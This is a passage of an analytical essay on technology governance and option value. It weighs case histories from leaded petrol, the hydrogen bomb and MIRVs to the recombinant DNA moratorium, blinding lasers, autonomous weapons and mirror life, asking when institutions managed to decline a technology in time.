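Environmental economists faced this problem when applying option value to climate change. *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities* (Kolstad, 1996) describes two opposing reasons for holding back. A society that expects to learn more may want to emit less today, in case the damage is permanent, but also to spend less on pollution-control equipment, in case the money is wasted. In earlier work, summarised by Pindyck (1998) in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, Kolstad found that faster learning favours lower emissions now if the policy has no sunk cost. If some of the cost is sunk, uncertainty could favour either lower or higher emissions now.

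Acting early also has what Pindyck calls a "sunk benefit", because a policy adopted today prevents damage that no later policy could undo. In his example, a government can pay $2 billion once to eliminate a pollutant emitted at 300,000 tons a year. Each ton in the environment does $20 of damage a year, and 2% of the accumulated pollutant disappears annually. A conventional analysis would recommend acting once annual damage reached $16 a ton. But future damage is uncertain and the government cannot recover its $2 billion, so under Pindyck's model it should wait until the figure reaches $32. If future damage is twice as variable, the threshold is almost $60.

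Permanent damage is a reason to act sooner. In another version of Pindyck's model, the government should act when the stock of pollutant reaches about 13 million tons if the pollutant decays by 2% a year, but at less than 7 million tons if it never decays. Greater uncertainty still leads to more delay in every version. Pindyck explains that adopting the policy commits society to the whole future cost at once, whereas waiting briefly adds only a little pollution.

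That result does not automatically apply to closing windows. In Pindyck's model, pollution builds up while the government waits, but the policy never gets more expensive and will still cost $2 billion in ten years. This is the case where *q* is zero, and waiting is also the better choice there in the worked example. Pindyck says his assumption that all policy costs are sunk may be extreme. It is safer to conclude, as Kolstad does, that irreversibility by itself does not favour acting early or late, and that the answer depends on which commitment would be harder to escape.

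### The case against regulating early

The legal scholar Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that a new law is often the harder commitment to escape. He describes a recurring cycle in which people marvel at an invention, come to fear it and then legislate. The Catholic Church, for example, first hailed printing as a "divine art", but it required approval for new books and drew up an index of forbidden ones after the Reformation had shown that presses could also be used against it.

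Dickinson makes several separate arguments against early rules:

- Legislators cannot know enough. Following the economist Friedrich Hayek, he holds that the relevant knowledge lies scattered among individuals. To write good rules for self-driving cars, legislators would need to understand the sensors and software, and also local roads, weather, traffic habits and how much risk people in each place will accept.
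- Organised companies shape the rules. Small social networks found Mississippi's age-verification law impossible or too expensive to comply with, and one of them, Bluesky, stopped operating in the state.
- Rules outlive their reasons. A law can lock in an early design, and legislatures find it hard to repeal. Agencies face so many procedural hurdles that they put off updating their own regulations.
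- General law already covers much of the harm. Courts can apply the existing law of fraud, negligence and consumer protection to a deceptive website as they would to a deceptive salesman.

Dickinson accepts that law should sometimes respond to new technology, but he wants the changes to be rare, modest and general. His third argument is the strongest here because it applies the option-value argument to regulation itself. A permanent statute passed in ignorance is hard to undo, like a building on wild land. The argument therefore supports a moratorium that lapses unless the legislature renews it, rather than a detailed permanent code. A simple stop also requires less of the local knowledge that Hayek thought unattainable.

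The fourth argument is less convincing for technologies that may become entrenched. Courts mostly act after somebody has suffered harm and can show who caused it. Relying on them therefore means waiting, which works well if the technology is still easy to change when cases arrive. Dickinson also selects episodes of overreaction, which cannot show how often early restraint was a mistake.

### When nobody knows the probabilities

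All these calculations require a probability of harm and a probability that the window will close. For a new technology, there is no record of similar cases from which to estimate either. An institution only has to judge whether *q* is above or below the threshold of 4/7, but that threshold changes a lot with the probability of harm.

| Probability that the technology is harmful | How likely closing must be to justify declining now |
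|---|---|
| 10% | No probability is high enough |
| 15% | Above 81% |
| 20% | Above 57% |
| 30% | Above 33% |
| 50% | Above 14% |

Two experts who agree that the window has a 50% chance of closing will give opposite advice if one thinks harm is 15% likely and the other 30%. The calculation can help them see that they disagree about how likely harm is, but they need evidence to settle who is right, and early in a technology's life the evidence will seldom be good enough.

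Waiting may also fail to settle the question. Pindyck saw little sign that uncertainty over the costs of global warming, acid rain or species extinction would ever resolve, even if people's assessments kept shifting. If the answer never comes, waiting costs 10 + 10*q*, and the institution would have done better to decline at the start.

One way to decide without probabilities is to compare the worst outcomes. The worst loss is 10 from declining now and 80 from waiting, so this rule recommends declining. It would also recommend declining almost every successful technology. The rule still fails if lost benefits are counted, because the worst result of declining is then the loss of something as valuable as antibiotics, and the recommendation depends on which disaster someone happens to imagine.

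Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, use worst-case reasoning more sparingly. They find that when a regulator does not know how a company learns about its technology, the policy with the best guaranteed result is a cap on how fast the company may expand it. The regulator does not need to know about the company's research or its exact motives, but must start with a probability that the technology is harmful.

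## When the closing was foreseen, why was the chance lost?

A government can use rules for deciding when to decline a technology only if it knows the chance is closing, and knowing may not be enough. Three American cases suggest this: leaded petrol in the 1920s, the hydrogen bomb in 1952 and missiles with several warheads around 1970. In each case, somebody warned while declining was still fairly easy that it soon would not be, and explained why, but the government let the chance go.

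### Leaded petrol, 1922–26

Early car engines knocked because part of the fuel burned at the wrong moment. Knocking wasted power and kept engineers from raising the engine's compression. In December 1921, researchers at General Motors found that they could stop it by adding a few grams of tetraethyl lead to a gallon of petrol, for about a penny. Kovarik (2005) reports in *ETHYL* that Thomas Midgley, who ran the research, calculated in 1923 that the company could capture a fifth of the petrol market and make about $36 million a year.

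Declining the lead additive would have been cheap because other substances also prevented engine knock. Petrol blended with 10 to 20% alcohol resisted knock just as well, and American oil companies already sold blends containing benzene or butyl alcohol. In May 1925 the US Commerce Department reported that two dozen other industrial countries routinely used alcohol for this purpose. Midgley himself called alcohol "the fuel of the future" in an internal memo. Ford, a competitor, relayed a report that alcohol cost 10 to 20 cents a gallon to produce. At that price, the alcohol in a gallon of the blend would have cost 1 to 4 cents and replaced some of the petrol, so lead was cheaper by a few cents at most.

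Kovarik's evidence that these alternatives were practical is better than the evidence against, since much of it comes from the companies' own correspondence. Some writers have doubted that the alternatives were practical, and a 1986 textbook on lead toxicology maintained that nobody had ever found a cost-effective one.

Scientists warned General Motors about the harm from leaded gasoline before it went on sale in February 1923. Charles Kraus, who had worked on tetraethyl lead for many years, called it "a creeping and malicious poison". The US Public Health Service asked whether the compound might be a serious menace to public health. Midgley replied that the company had considered the problem very seriously, although it had no experimental data.

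The physiologist Yandell Henderson also foresaw the closing. In April 1925 he predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be in nearly universal use before the public and the government recognised the danger. He expected that many cars would by then be unable to run on anything else. This is recognition of the first degree, a dated warning from an outsider, and Henderson gave a mechanism that others could check. The first half of his forecast came true within a few years, when nearly all American petrol contained lead.

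An industrial disaster had already made the fuel easier to refuse when Henderson wrote. In October 1924, five workers at Standard Oil's new plant at Bayway, New Jersey, died within a week from lead poisoning that made them hallucinate and turn violent. The state closed the plant, and New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned sales. In May 1925 the Ethyl Corporation, which General Motors and Standard Oil had set up to market the additive, suspended sales until the government had investigated. A national ban then would only have made an existing halt permanent. But the fuel already had a foothold. Midgley told reporters after the Bayway deaths that more than 10,000 filling stations and garages had used it.

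The Public Health Service held a conference in Washington on 20 May, attended by more than 100 people from industry and public health. It was planned to last four or five days and include inventors of rival additives, but the conference decided that alternatives were outside its scope and ended after one day. The companies said that there was no substitute. Frank Howard of Standard Oil said that the industry did not feel justified in giving up a "gift from heaven" because of a possible hazard. In September he wrote privately to Charles Kettering, the head of research at General Motors, that benzene blends prevented knock at least as well as leaded petrol. He added that Standard's own blend was so well established around Baltimore and Washington that leaded petrol could not replace it.

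The Service then appointed six medical experts, who had about seven months. They reviewed a study of garage and filling-station workers in Cincinnati and Dayton, which found some damage to red blood cells but no obvious signs of lead poisoning. They judged the general public's exposure from a laboratory test by Ethyl, which suggested that 70% of the lead stayed in the engine. One member used this figure to estimate the amount of lead in city street air. Independent researchers who measured it in the 1960s found far more. In January 1926 the committee reported that there were, for the time being, "no good grounds" for a ban, and sales resumed that year.

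The committee cautioned that its result came from studying few people for a short time, and that widespread use might create conditions "very different from those studied by us". It wrote that the investigation "must not be allowed to lapse". This was a warning of the second degree, from an official expert body, that more leaded petrol might mean more poisoning. The committee did not add that more leaded petrol would also be harder to get rid of, which was Henderson's point and a better reason to keep sales suspended while the research went on.

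The investigation lapsed anyway. Independent research stalled for about 40 years, while the lead industry funded its own under Robert Kehoe, a university physiologist who was also Ethyl's medical director. Kehoe held that lead was harmless below a certain threshold and that the public absorbed much less than that. The most damaging challenge came from a geochemist, Clair Patterson, who kept finding lead contamination in his laboratory while trying to work out the age of the Earth. In 1965 he reported that the air of the northern hemisphere contained 1,000 times the natural amount of lead.

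Leaded petrol proved hard to remove, but it never reached a point of no return. The US Clean Air Act of 1970 required a 90% cut in three other exhaust pollutants. General Motors thought the catalytic converter was the best way to achieve this, and because lead ruined converters, the company had good reason to want lead-free petrol. It also had little reason to defend the additive, having sold its share of Ethyl in 1962. In 1973 the Environmental Protection Agency ordered refiners to reduce lead in stages. Ethyl sued and won in 1974, then lost in 1976 when the full appeals court reconsidered the case.

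Filling stations installed pumps for unleaded petrol for new cars and kept selling leaded petrol for old ones. In 1985, about ten years after the first cars with catalytic converters, 40% of the petrol sold in the United States was still leaded. Leaded petrol disappeared from American roads in 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

The World Bank estimated in 1996 that the health savings from phasing out leaded fuel were worth more than ten times the cost of switching. Declining late was therefore affordable, and most of the harm from waiting had been to people's health. When the American reduction began, children under six had an average of 16.5 micrograms of lead in each decilitre of blood. By 1996 the average was 3.6. Henderson was right that the fuel would become much harder to refuse, but much of the difficulty went away once the car industry wanted it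 gone.

### The first hydrogen bomb test, 1952

An atomic bomb splits heavy nuclei, and a hydrogen bomb uses the energy of an atomic bomb to fuse light ones. In the 1940s, physicists expected a hydrogen bomb to be about a thousand times more powerful. The simple way to decline it was for the United States and the Soviet Union to promise not to test one. The promise needed no inspectors, because neither country could be sure that such a device worked without exploding it, and each could detect a large explosion from outside the other's borders, as the United States had detected the first Soviet atomic bomb in 1949. But the promise had to come before the first successful test, because afterwards at least one side would know how to make the weapon and could build more without testing.

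At least one scientist guessed the timetable early. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) quotes a letter of May 1945 from James Conant, a chemist who helped direct American wartime research. Conant wanted the government to pursue the hydrogen bomb and international arms control with equal priority, and he thought it had "about 5-10 years to do both". The first hydrogen bomb test took place seven and a half years after the letter.

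In October 1949, after the Soviet atomic test, the US government asked the General Advisory Committee, its main scientific advisers on nuclear weapons, whether to start an intensive programme to develop the hydrogen bomb. The committee, chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, unanimously hoped that the country could avoid developing it. Most members wanted an unconditional American commitment not to do so. The physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi proposed instead that the United States invite other nations to join it in a pledge not to develop the bomb. They wrote that even without a system of controls, a test by another power "could be detected by available physical means".

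McGeorge Bundy, who had been President Kennedy's national security adviser, wrote in The New York Review of Books in 1982 that nobody ever put the Fermi–Rabi idea to President Truman. Truman had appointed three senior officials to advise him, but their staffs did not study the idea. On 31 January 1950 the three met him for seven minutes. By one account he asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, everyone nodded, and he said that in that case there was no choice. Bundy thinks this was the right answer to the question Truman faced, whether to build the weapon or abstain alone, but a mutual test ban was a third possibility.

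The idea did not reach him for several reasons. The whole debate was secret, so neither the press nor the public could raise it. Fermi and Rabi did not lobby for it. Oppenheimer, who understood the idea well, warned a colleague that any plan less strict than the existing American proposal for controlling atomic energy would cause too much dissent to be approved in time.

Work on the bomb went badly at first. Calculations in 1950 showed that the design favoured by the physicist Edward Teller would not work. Early in 1951 he and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a different one, and by 1952 the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos was preparing a full-scale test for November. The Defense Department wanted to go even faster. In *Intensification of the Thermonuclear Weapons Program*, Foster, the acting secretary of defense, wrote that recent developments were significant enough for the government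 to re-evaluate its effort.

That spring the State Department assembled a panel of consultants on disarmament, again with Oppenheimer as chairman and with Bundy as its secretary. According to the department's *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952), Vannevar Bush, the engineer who had run American wartime research, suggested on 6 May that the United States tell the Soviet Union it would not test a hydrogen bomb if the Soviets gave the same assurance. The United States would then find out whether the Soviets kept their word without inspecting their territory. Bush offered this as an example of a possible kind of agreement rather than a firm proposal.

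John Ferguson, of the department's policy planning staff, was doubtful. The American position in disarmament talks was that disclosure and verification had to come first, and he thought an agreement without inspection would lead people to believe that neither was essential. His chief, Paul Nitze, had already told the meeting that it was extremely hard to define what each side would have to stop in a general arms standstill, and that a freeze was useful only as a step towards a wider agreement. Ferguson's objection is strange, because the point of insisting on verification was to know whether the Soviets were cheating, and a test ban would have shown that without inspection.

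Other kinds of control were already much harder to check. *Letter to Mr. Allen W. Dulles from McGeorge Bundy* (Bundy, 1952) enclosed the minutes of the panel's June meeting, which discussed how to verify a limit on existing atomic bombs. Two technical guests thought that a few hundred inspectors could rule out a major secret arms effort, provided that they could visit any acknowledged arms plant, and other sites if they showed cause. But even an inspection accurate to within about 10% would leave room to hide some bomb material. The panel was willing to accept that uncertainty, though a ban on testing hydrogen bombs would not have required it to while no such bombs existed.

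The panel later argued in writing for postponing the test, partly because a test ban could work without inspectors, which was recognition of the second degree. According to Bundy in The New York Review of Books, Bush also told the secretary of state, Dean Acheson, that he feared the first true hydrogen bomb test would destroy the last chance of blocking these weapons. Acheson would not try to change the plan because he thought it had too much technical success and political support behind it, and Bundy considers him almost surely right. In October the government rejected a postponement, and the secretary of defense, Robert Lovett, wanted any papers on the idea destroyed. The test took place on 1 November.

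A verifiable ban was still technically possible that morning, but the political chance had been closing since 1950, as the programme gained a presidential order, a design that seemed likely to work and a test date. It had none of these in 1949, so Fermi and Rabi made their proposal at a much better time than Bush did.

Moscow probably would not have agreed at either time. At the panel's June meeting, a specialist on the Soviet Union saw no reason to delay the American weapon and thought it clear that the Soviets would build their own in any case. A scientist disagreed, saying that an American success would greatly stimulate Soviet work, which might otherwise not go ahead because the hydrogen bomb was more a weapon of horror than a means of deciding a war. The specialist was probably right, since Bundy later found no evidence that the Soviet government had hesitated, and historians generally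 doubt that Stalin would have reciprocated.

Still, the United States would have risked little by asking. The physicist Herbert York compared the two countries' tests and concluded that the Americans could have waited for the first Soviet hydrogen bomb test and still had time to match it, protected in the meantime by their much larger stock of atomic bombs. Bundy accepts this on technical grounds but thinks that a president who had abstained alone would have suffered terrible political damage when the Soviets tested. That objection is serious for York's scenario but weaker for a postponement of some months while diplomats sounded out Moscow.

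The test may also have helped the Soviet designers. Bush and Oppenheimer had worried that it would, and Hirsch and Mathews (1990) argue in *The H-Bomb* that they were right to worry. A competent laboratory could infer from the mixture of isotopes in the fallout that the fuel had been under extreme compression, which was the secret of the Teller–Ulam design. Hans Bethe, the wartime head of theoretical physics at Los Alamos, agreed that the Soviets could have learned this from the debris. The British did learn it from the debris of a Soviet test in 1955. Veterans of the Soviet programme have denied that they learned anything useful from the American debris, so the question remains unsettled.

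### Missiles with several warheads, 1968–70

A missile with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles, or MIRVs, can send each of its warheads to a different target. The United States first flight-tested two such missiles in August 1968, the land-based Minuteman III and the submarine-launched Poseidon. The Soviet Union was several years behind.

The easier option was again to ban tests. Missile tests cover thousands of kilometres in the open, so the other side can use ships and radars to watch the warheads separate and fall. Neither country was likely to rely on such a complicated system without testing it repeatedly. A ban on deployment was much harder to check. A missile with three warheads under its nose cone looks the same in satellite images as a missile with one, and an inspector would have to open it to be sure. So once the tests were complete, an agreement would need a kind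 of inspection that the Soviet government had long refused.

Edward Brooke, a Republican senator from Massachusetts, campaigned in 1969 for both countries to stop testing before this happened. In April 1970 the Senate voted 72 to 6 for a resolution asking President Nixon to propose an immediate suspension of the deployment of all strategic nuclear weapons, offensive and defensive. The resolution asked for more than a ban on MIRV tests, and it did not bind him. The vote fell short of the third degree of recognition because the president, not the Senate, had to accept the argument, though the four degrees are an imperfect fit for the Senate, which is not an expert body.

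Arms control talks were under way in Vienna that spring. The American delegation offered to ban testing and deploying MIRVs if inspectors could visit missile sites, a condition Moscow was bound to refuse. The Soviet delegation offered to ban production and deployment but not testing, which was the only one of these activities Washington could check from a distance. The first Minuteman III missiles entered service in June. The arms agreement of 1972 limited the number of missile launchers but not the number of warheads. In 1973 the Soviet Union began testing its own MIRVs, which it then deployed on larger missiles that could carry more warheads.

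Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser in 1970, told reporters in December 1974 that he wished he had thought through the implications of a world with MIRVs more carefully in 1969 and 1970. His regret suggests that the decision mattered, but it does not show that an agreement was available. By the spring of 1970 the Americans had more than a year and a half of test results and the Soviets had none. A test ban would therefore have preserved an American lead, which is presumably why the Soviet offer did not restrict testing.

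A ban would have been fairer before August 1968, when neither side had flown a MIRV. The two governments were about to announce arms talks that month, but Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia and the talks did not begin until November 1969.

### Burden of proof, authority, rivalry and money

In all three cases, the burden of proof fell mostly on the people who wanted to hold back. The 1926 committee asked whether it had good grounds for banning leaded petrol. The fuel had been on sale for less than three years, so the committee could hardly have had much evidence about a poison that accumulates slowly. If it had asked whether Ethyl had shown the fuel to be safe in widespread use, the same evidence would have kept sales suspended. The appeals court took a similar approach in 1976, when it held that the Clean Air Act was precautionary and did not require proof of actual harm.

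Similarly, Acheson reasonably asked why American restraint should lead to Soviet restraint, and The New York Review of Books essay concedes that Conant and Oppenheimer never had a solid answer. But nobody demanded equally solid evidence that a delay would endanger the United States, and York later found that it would not have.

Those who recognised the closing also lacked the power to act on it. No federal law let the Public Health Service ban a fuel, and Ethyl had halted national sales by its own choice and could resume them. The disarmament panel had even less authority. According to the State Department's *Memorandum for the Files* (1952), it widened its own terms of reference to ask whether serious disarmament work had any place in American security policy. It also decided that the disarmament staffs of the State and Defense Departments could not usefully contribute at that stage. This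 left the panel free to think but gave no department a stake in its conclusions. The Senate had more power over MIRVs because Congress funded the missiles, but it asked the president to negotiate while continuing to vote for the funding.

Rivalry mattered most in the two weapons cases, but it also played a part in the case of leaded petrol. In 1923 Irénée du Pont, whose company manufactured the lead additive, told his technical director to treat the project "like a war order", because every day saved was a day's advantage over possible competitors. But a national law could have stopped all the American petrol companies at once. Nobody could pass such a law for the United States and the Soviet Union, so each government needed some other assurance that the other would hold back, which it had for tests. The harder problem was that a halt favours whichever side is ahead, and by 1970 it was obvious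 which side that was. In 1952 neither country had tested a hydrogen bomb, so a ban then would have been more even-handed than the later one on MIRVs, though the Americans were probably closer to success.

Leaded petrol is the only case in which a lack of research money did damage, and there it may have been decisive. The 1926 committee's plan to allow the fuel, study its effects and reconsider was reasonable in principle. But as the worked example of waiting showed, such a plan achieves little unless somebody does the research. The committee recommended asking Congress for money to continue the studies under the Surgeon General, who headed the Public Health Service. Nobody acted on the recommendation, and sales could resume whether or not anyone did the research. Committee member C. E. A. Winslow, a Yale public health expert, also recommended an intensive search for less poisonous additives,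 but nothing came of that either. The companies had every reason to supply the missing research themselves. In the 1960s a Public Health Service official remarked that it was extremely unusual in medicine for one small group to do all the research on a subject.

The two weapons warnings also left too little time to negotiate an agreement. The disarmament panel planned to do most of its work in August and early September 1952, for a test due on 1 November. Even a sympathetic president could not have negotiated a treaty with Stalin in eight weeks, so the panel could hope at most for a postponement. The Senate voted on strategic weapons two months before the first MIRVs entered service. Henderson's warning came early enough, because the government only had to keep the fuel off the market. He spoke a few weeks before Ethyl suspended sales and nine months before the committee reported.

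## When did institutions decline in time?

Henderson predicted that leaded petrol would soon be too common to refuse, but he had no power over the companies that sold it. The biologists who paused recombinant DNA research in 1974, by contrast, ran the laboratories and could stop work within months, but they said very little about whether stopping would be harder later.

### Recombinant DNA

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to make recombinant DNA (DNA joined from different organisms) by combining genes from a monkey virus with bacterial genes. His student Janet Mertz wanted to put the result into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumours in hamsters, and Robert Pollack, who taught a summer course that Mertz attended, telephoned Berg to object. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, recounts that Berg consulted other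 scientists and decided that autumn to postpone the *E. coli* experiment.

Berg's decision restrained only his own laboratory. Over the next two years, other researchers made DNA much easier to join. At a conference in June 1973, Herbert Boyer described his experiments with Stanley Cohen, and somebody called out that they could now combine any DNA. Laboratories began asking for the materials. According to TIME's *DOOMSDAY*, some of the requests came from scientists planning the same type of experiment Berg had given up, and he recalled being "really shocked."

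The conference asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the risks, and the Academy turned to Berg. He and six colleagues met for one day in April 1974. That July, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974) published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a letter asking scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment. One could give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. The lead time was about three months, and no law was needed.

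Under the letter's terms, the moratorium would last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or had adequate methods to stop the new molecules from spreading. The letter also called for an international meeting early in 1975, so everyone knew roughly when the question would come up again. But it did not say how much evaluation would be enough, which anyone drafting conditions for ending a pause on AI must also decide.

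Berg and his colleagues do not seem to have acted out of concern that their chance to stop was closing. They described their concern as one of "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and mentioned that several groups were planning experiments, but did not argue that a later stop would be harder to arrange. Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, found that the scientists thought almost entirely about immediate dangers. David Baltimore, one of the organisers of the 1975 meeting, told her that participants spent little time on dangers five or more years away. Berg must have noticed how quickly the technique was spreading, since the requests had shocked him. But the letter falls short of the fourth degree of recognition because it does not argue that stopping would become harder.

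The moratorium held everywhere, despite protests. The field was so small that its leading figures could fit into one conference centre, and most knew one another. In the United States, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) paid for the vast majority of the research and could withhold money from anyone who broke the moratorium. Some scientists went beyond the letter's requests. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, pledged to stop experiments he had already begun and sent hundreds of colleagues a 16-page memorandum arguing for tighter restrictions.

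About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, on the Californian coast, in February 1975. James Watson, who had signed the letter, called for an end to the moratorium, and the biologist Maxine Singer asked him what had changed in six months. Not much had changed as far as the hazards were concerned. Fredrickson points out that answers about the hazards would ultimately have to come from the experiments the scientists had stopped. A moratorium has little option value in that situation.

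The scientists resolved this through the other half of their condition, which concerned safeguards. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, promoted working with bacteria and viruses too weak to survive outside a laboratory. Because they expected to have that safeguard, participants did not need to know how dangerous the molecules were. On the last morning, seven months after the moratorium began, they overwhelmingly agreed that "the pause is over" and that work should proceed with safeguards. Only four or five people, Watson among them, voted against the final statement.

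An NIH committee adopted the statement as interim rules the next day, and full guidelines followed in July 1976. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* explains that the guidelines assigned each type of experiment one of four levels of laboratory protection and one of three levels of biological safety. At the middle biological level, researchers had to use bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

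The guidelines also allowed for amendment. A conference in 1977 dismissed the fear that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* could become a dangerous germ, and the NIH substantially relaxed the rules from the end of 1978. By 2015 they placed few constraints on research. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, writes that scientists had done hundreds of millions of experiments without any documented hazard to public health. This is a fairly good answer to Dickinson's worry that early rules outlive their reasons. These rules didn't outlive theirs, probably because they were conditions for receiving grants rather than a statute, and the people who had to follow them helped revise them.

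The case is weaker evidence of restraint than its reputation suggests. The participants gave up a few kinds of experiment for a few months, and Grace doubts, with good reason, that they would have shut down a large part of the field on a mere suspicion of serious danger. They wanted to get back to work, and they also feared that the government would regulate them if they did not regulate themselves. On the third evening, a panel of lawyers told them how an injured technician might sue.

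They were also lucky with their timing. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, shows that commercial interests were forming while the moratorium was under discussion. Cohen submitted an invention disclosure to Stanford's licensing office in June 1974, a month before the letter appeared with his and Boyer's signatures. Stanford applied for a patent in November, during the moratorium. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in April 1976, and researchers at his university later broke the guidelines in the race to clone the insulin gene.

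Thirty years later, Berg wrote that scientists had settled the matter "before an entrenched, intransigent and chronic opposition developed". His remark came too late to show that they recognized at the time that the chance was closing, but the dates support his claim. If the signatories had proposed the moratorium in 1978 instead, they would have been asking companies with investors to stop, and some of them would have owned shares in those companies.

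### Blinding lasers

Armies were already using lasers to measure distances and guide bombs when some began to develop lasers to damage eyes. At a Red Cross conference in 1986, Sweden and Switzerland proposed outlawing such weapons but found little support. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, held four meetings between 1989 and 1991, where military officers, eye specialists and lawyers discussed what the weapons could do and how people cope with sudden blindness.

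By then the weapons were nearly ready. The US Army sent two prototypes of a vehicle-mounted laser called Stingray to the Gulf in 1991 but did not use them in combat. By 1995 it was preparing to buy a rifle-mounted laser. A Chinese state company was advertising a portable laser, the ZM-87, and listed injuring the enemy's eyes among its uses.

The Red Cross argued mainly that blinding people deliberately is cruel. It also warned that blinding lasers were small and fairly cheap, and would spread to armed groups and criminals once armies had bought them in quantity, which implied that the time to decline them was before then.

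For years the US Defense Department opposed a ban on blinding lasers, arguing that blinding an enemy was no worse than killing him. It also worried that soldiers using ordinary range-finders would be accused of war crimes whenever someone happened to look into the beam. The Red Cross, Human Rights Watch and members of Congress pressed it to reconsider. On 1 September 1995, Defense Secretary William Perry announced that the department would prohibit the use of lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness and would support an international ban. The Army cancelled its rifle laser that autumn.

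Governments adopted the ban in Vienna on 13 October 1995 as a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons governments consider indiscriminate or needlessly cruel. The protocol forbids states to use or transfer lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. It does not ban their manufacture or provide for inspections. It also exempts accidental blinding by lasers with other purposes, which resolved the Pentagon's worry about range-finders.

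It is hard to tell how much the closing window influenced governments. The warning reached at least the second degree, since the Red Cross published the findings of its expert meetings. Perry had an obvious interest in keeping cheap blinding lasers out of other hands, which is close to the Red Cross's point about their spread. But the public argument was mostly about cruelty, which would have been a reason to ban the weapons whether or not the window was closing.

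The Vienna conference also tried to tighten the rules on landmines but failed to reach agreement. The same governments negotiated both subjects in the same weeks, and any one of them could block a decision on either. Landmines are easy to define and had far more victims than blinding lasers, which had almost none. But many armies had mines in their stockpiles and battle plans, while hardly any had come to depend on blinding lasers.

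### Autonomous weapons

In November 2013 the parties to the same convention agreed to discuss autonomous weapons, which, once switched on, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. They agreed to start developing rules 13 years later, on 21 November 2026.

Governments delayed despite warnings. In 2017 the founders of more than a hundred robotics and AI companies wrote to the convention's members. "We do not have long to act," they said, because the weapons would be hard to give up once they existed. In 2023 the UN secretary-general and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross jointly asked governments to conclude a treaty by 2026.

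The 2026 agreement falls well short of what they asked for. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) reports that opposition from the United States, Russia and Israel weakened the text, which leaves open whether any rules will be legally binding. Halfway through the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 governments in favour of a binding agreement (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The reluctant governments were those that have the technology, according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026).

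The United States and China both had blinding lasers close to production in 1995, and both later joined the protocol. Countries can therefore give up a weapon even when they are close to producing it. The need for consensus does not explain the difference between the two sets of talks either, because it applied to both.

Military value explains more. A blinding laser disables people its operator can see, which a rifle also does. Autonomy lets a drone reach its target after the enemy has jammed its radio link, and lets one soldier supervise many drones. The war in Ukraine has made both abilities look very valuable. A country that gave them up while its rival kept them would be at a real disadvantage, whereas an army that gave up blinding lasers lost little, even if another army cheated. That is presumably why governments could accept a protocol without inspections. Also, no country had a lead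 in blinding lasers worth protecting, as one did with MIRVs.

Autonomous weapons are also harder to define than blinding lasers. An official can usually tell from a laser's specifications and advertising whether the manufacturer designed it to blind people, but autonomy is a matter of degree. Warships have carried guns that fire automatically at incoming missiles since about 1980, and hardly anybody wants to ban those. With other weapons, an operator may formally approve every target but have only seconds to do so. A software update can move a weapon from one category to another without changing anything an inspector could see.

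Governments also banned blinding lasers before anyone had used them much. Armies have introduced autonomy function by function, so there was never a distinct first use that might have focused attention. The slow talks partly caused this difference, because autonomous weapons improved and spread during them.

Of the three, military value seems to matter most. The landmine talks of 1995 show that a clear definition is not enough, and blinding lasers show that governments will give up a weapon they are about to buy if they do not expect to need it. Governments might still agree to some limits on autonomous weapons, such as banning those that target people rather than vehicles or requiring that a human be able to call off an attack. But the broad ban that campaigners wanted in 2013 would now mean taking weapons away from armies at war.

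### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, left-handed and right-handed, and life on Earth consistently uses one form of each. A mirror cell, which nobody has yet made, would be built entirely from the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria might evade many of the defences that people, animals and plants have against ordinary bacteria. If mirror bacteria escaped and spread, nobody could recall them.

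Some of the 38 had wanted to build mirror cells themselves. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, gave up her own project after looking into the risks. As with recombinant DNA, the warning came from people who had something to lose from it, which probably made others take it more seriously.

The scientists thought that mirror bacteria were at least a decade away and would require large investments. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein 2026) gives a range of 10 to 30 years. The scientists presented this delay as an opportunity to prevent the danger before anyone could create it, and they expected the opportunity to end because the technical obstacles would eventually be overcome. This is a very clear case of people recognizing such an opportunity in time.

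They also placed the burden of proof on anyone who wanted to create mirror organisms. They recommended that nobody create them, and that funders not pay for the attempt, unless compelling evidence emerged that the organisms would not be extraordinarily dangerous. Unlike with leaded petrol, a lack of evidence means the restraint continues.

Other scientists and institutions took up the warning quickly. In February 2025, researchers met at Asilomar for the fiftieth anniversary of the recombinant DNA meeting, and many signed a statement against creating mirror life. Conferences followed in Paris and Manchester that year, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. John Glass, of the J. Craig Venter Institute, told *Nature* that "pretty much everyone agrees" that making mirror life is a very bad idea.

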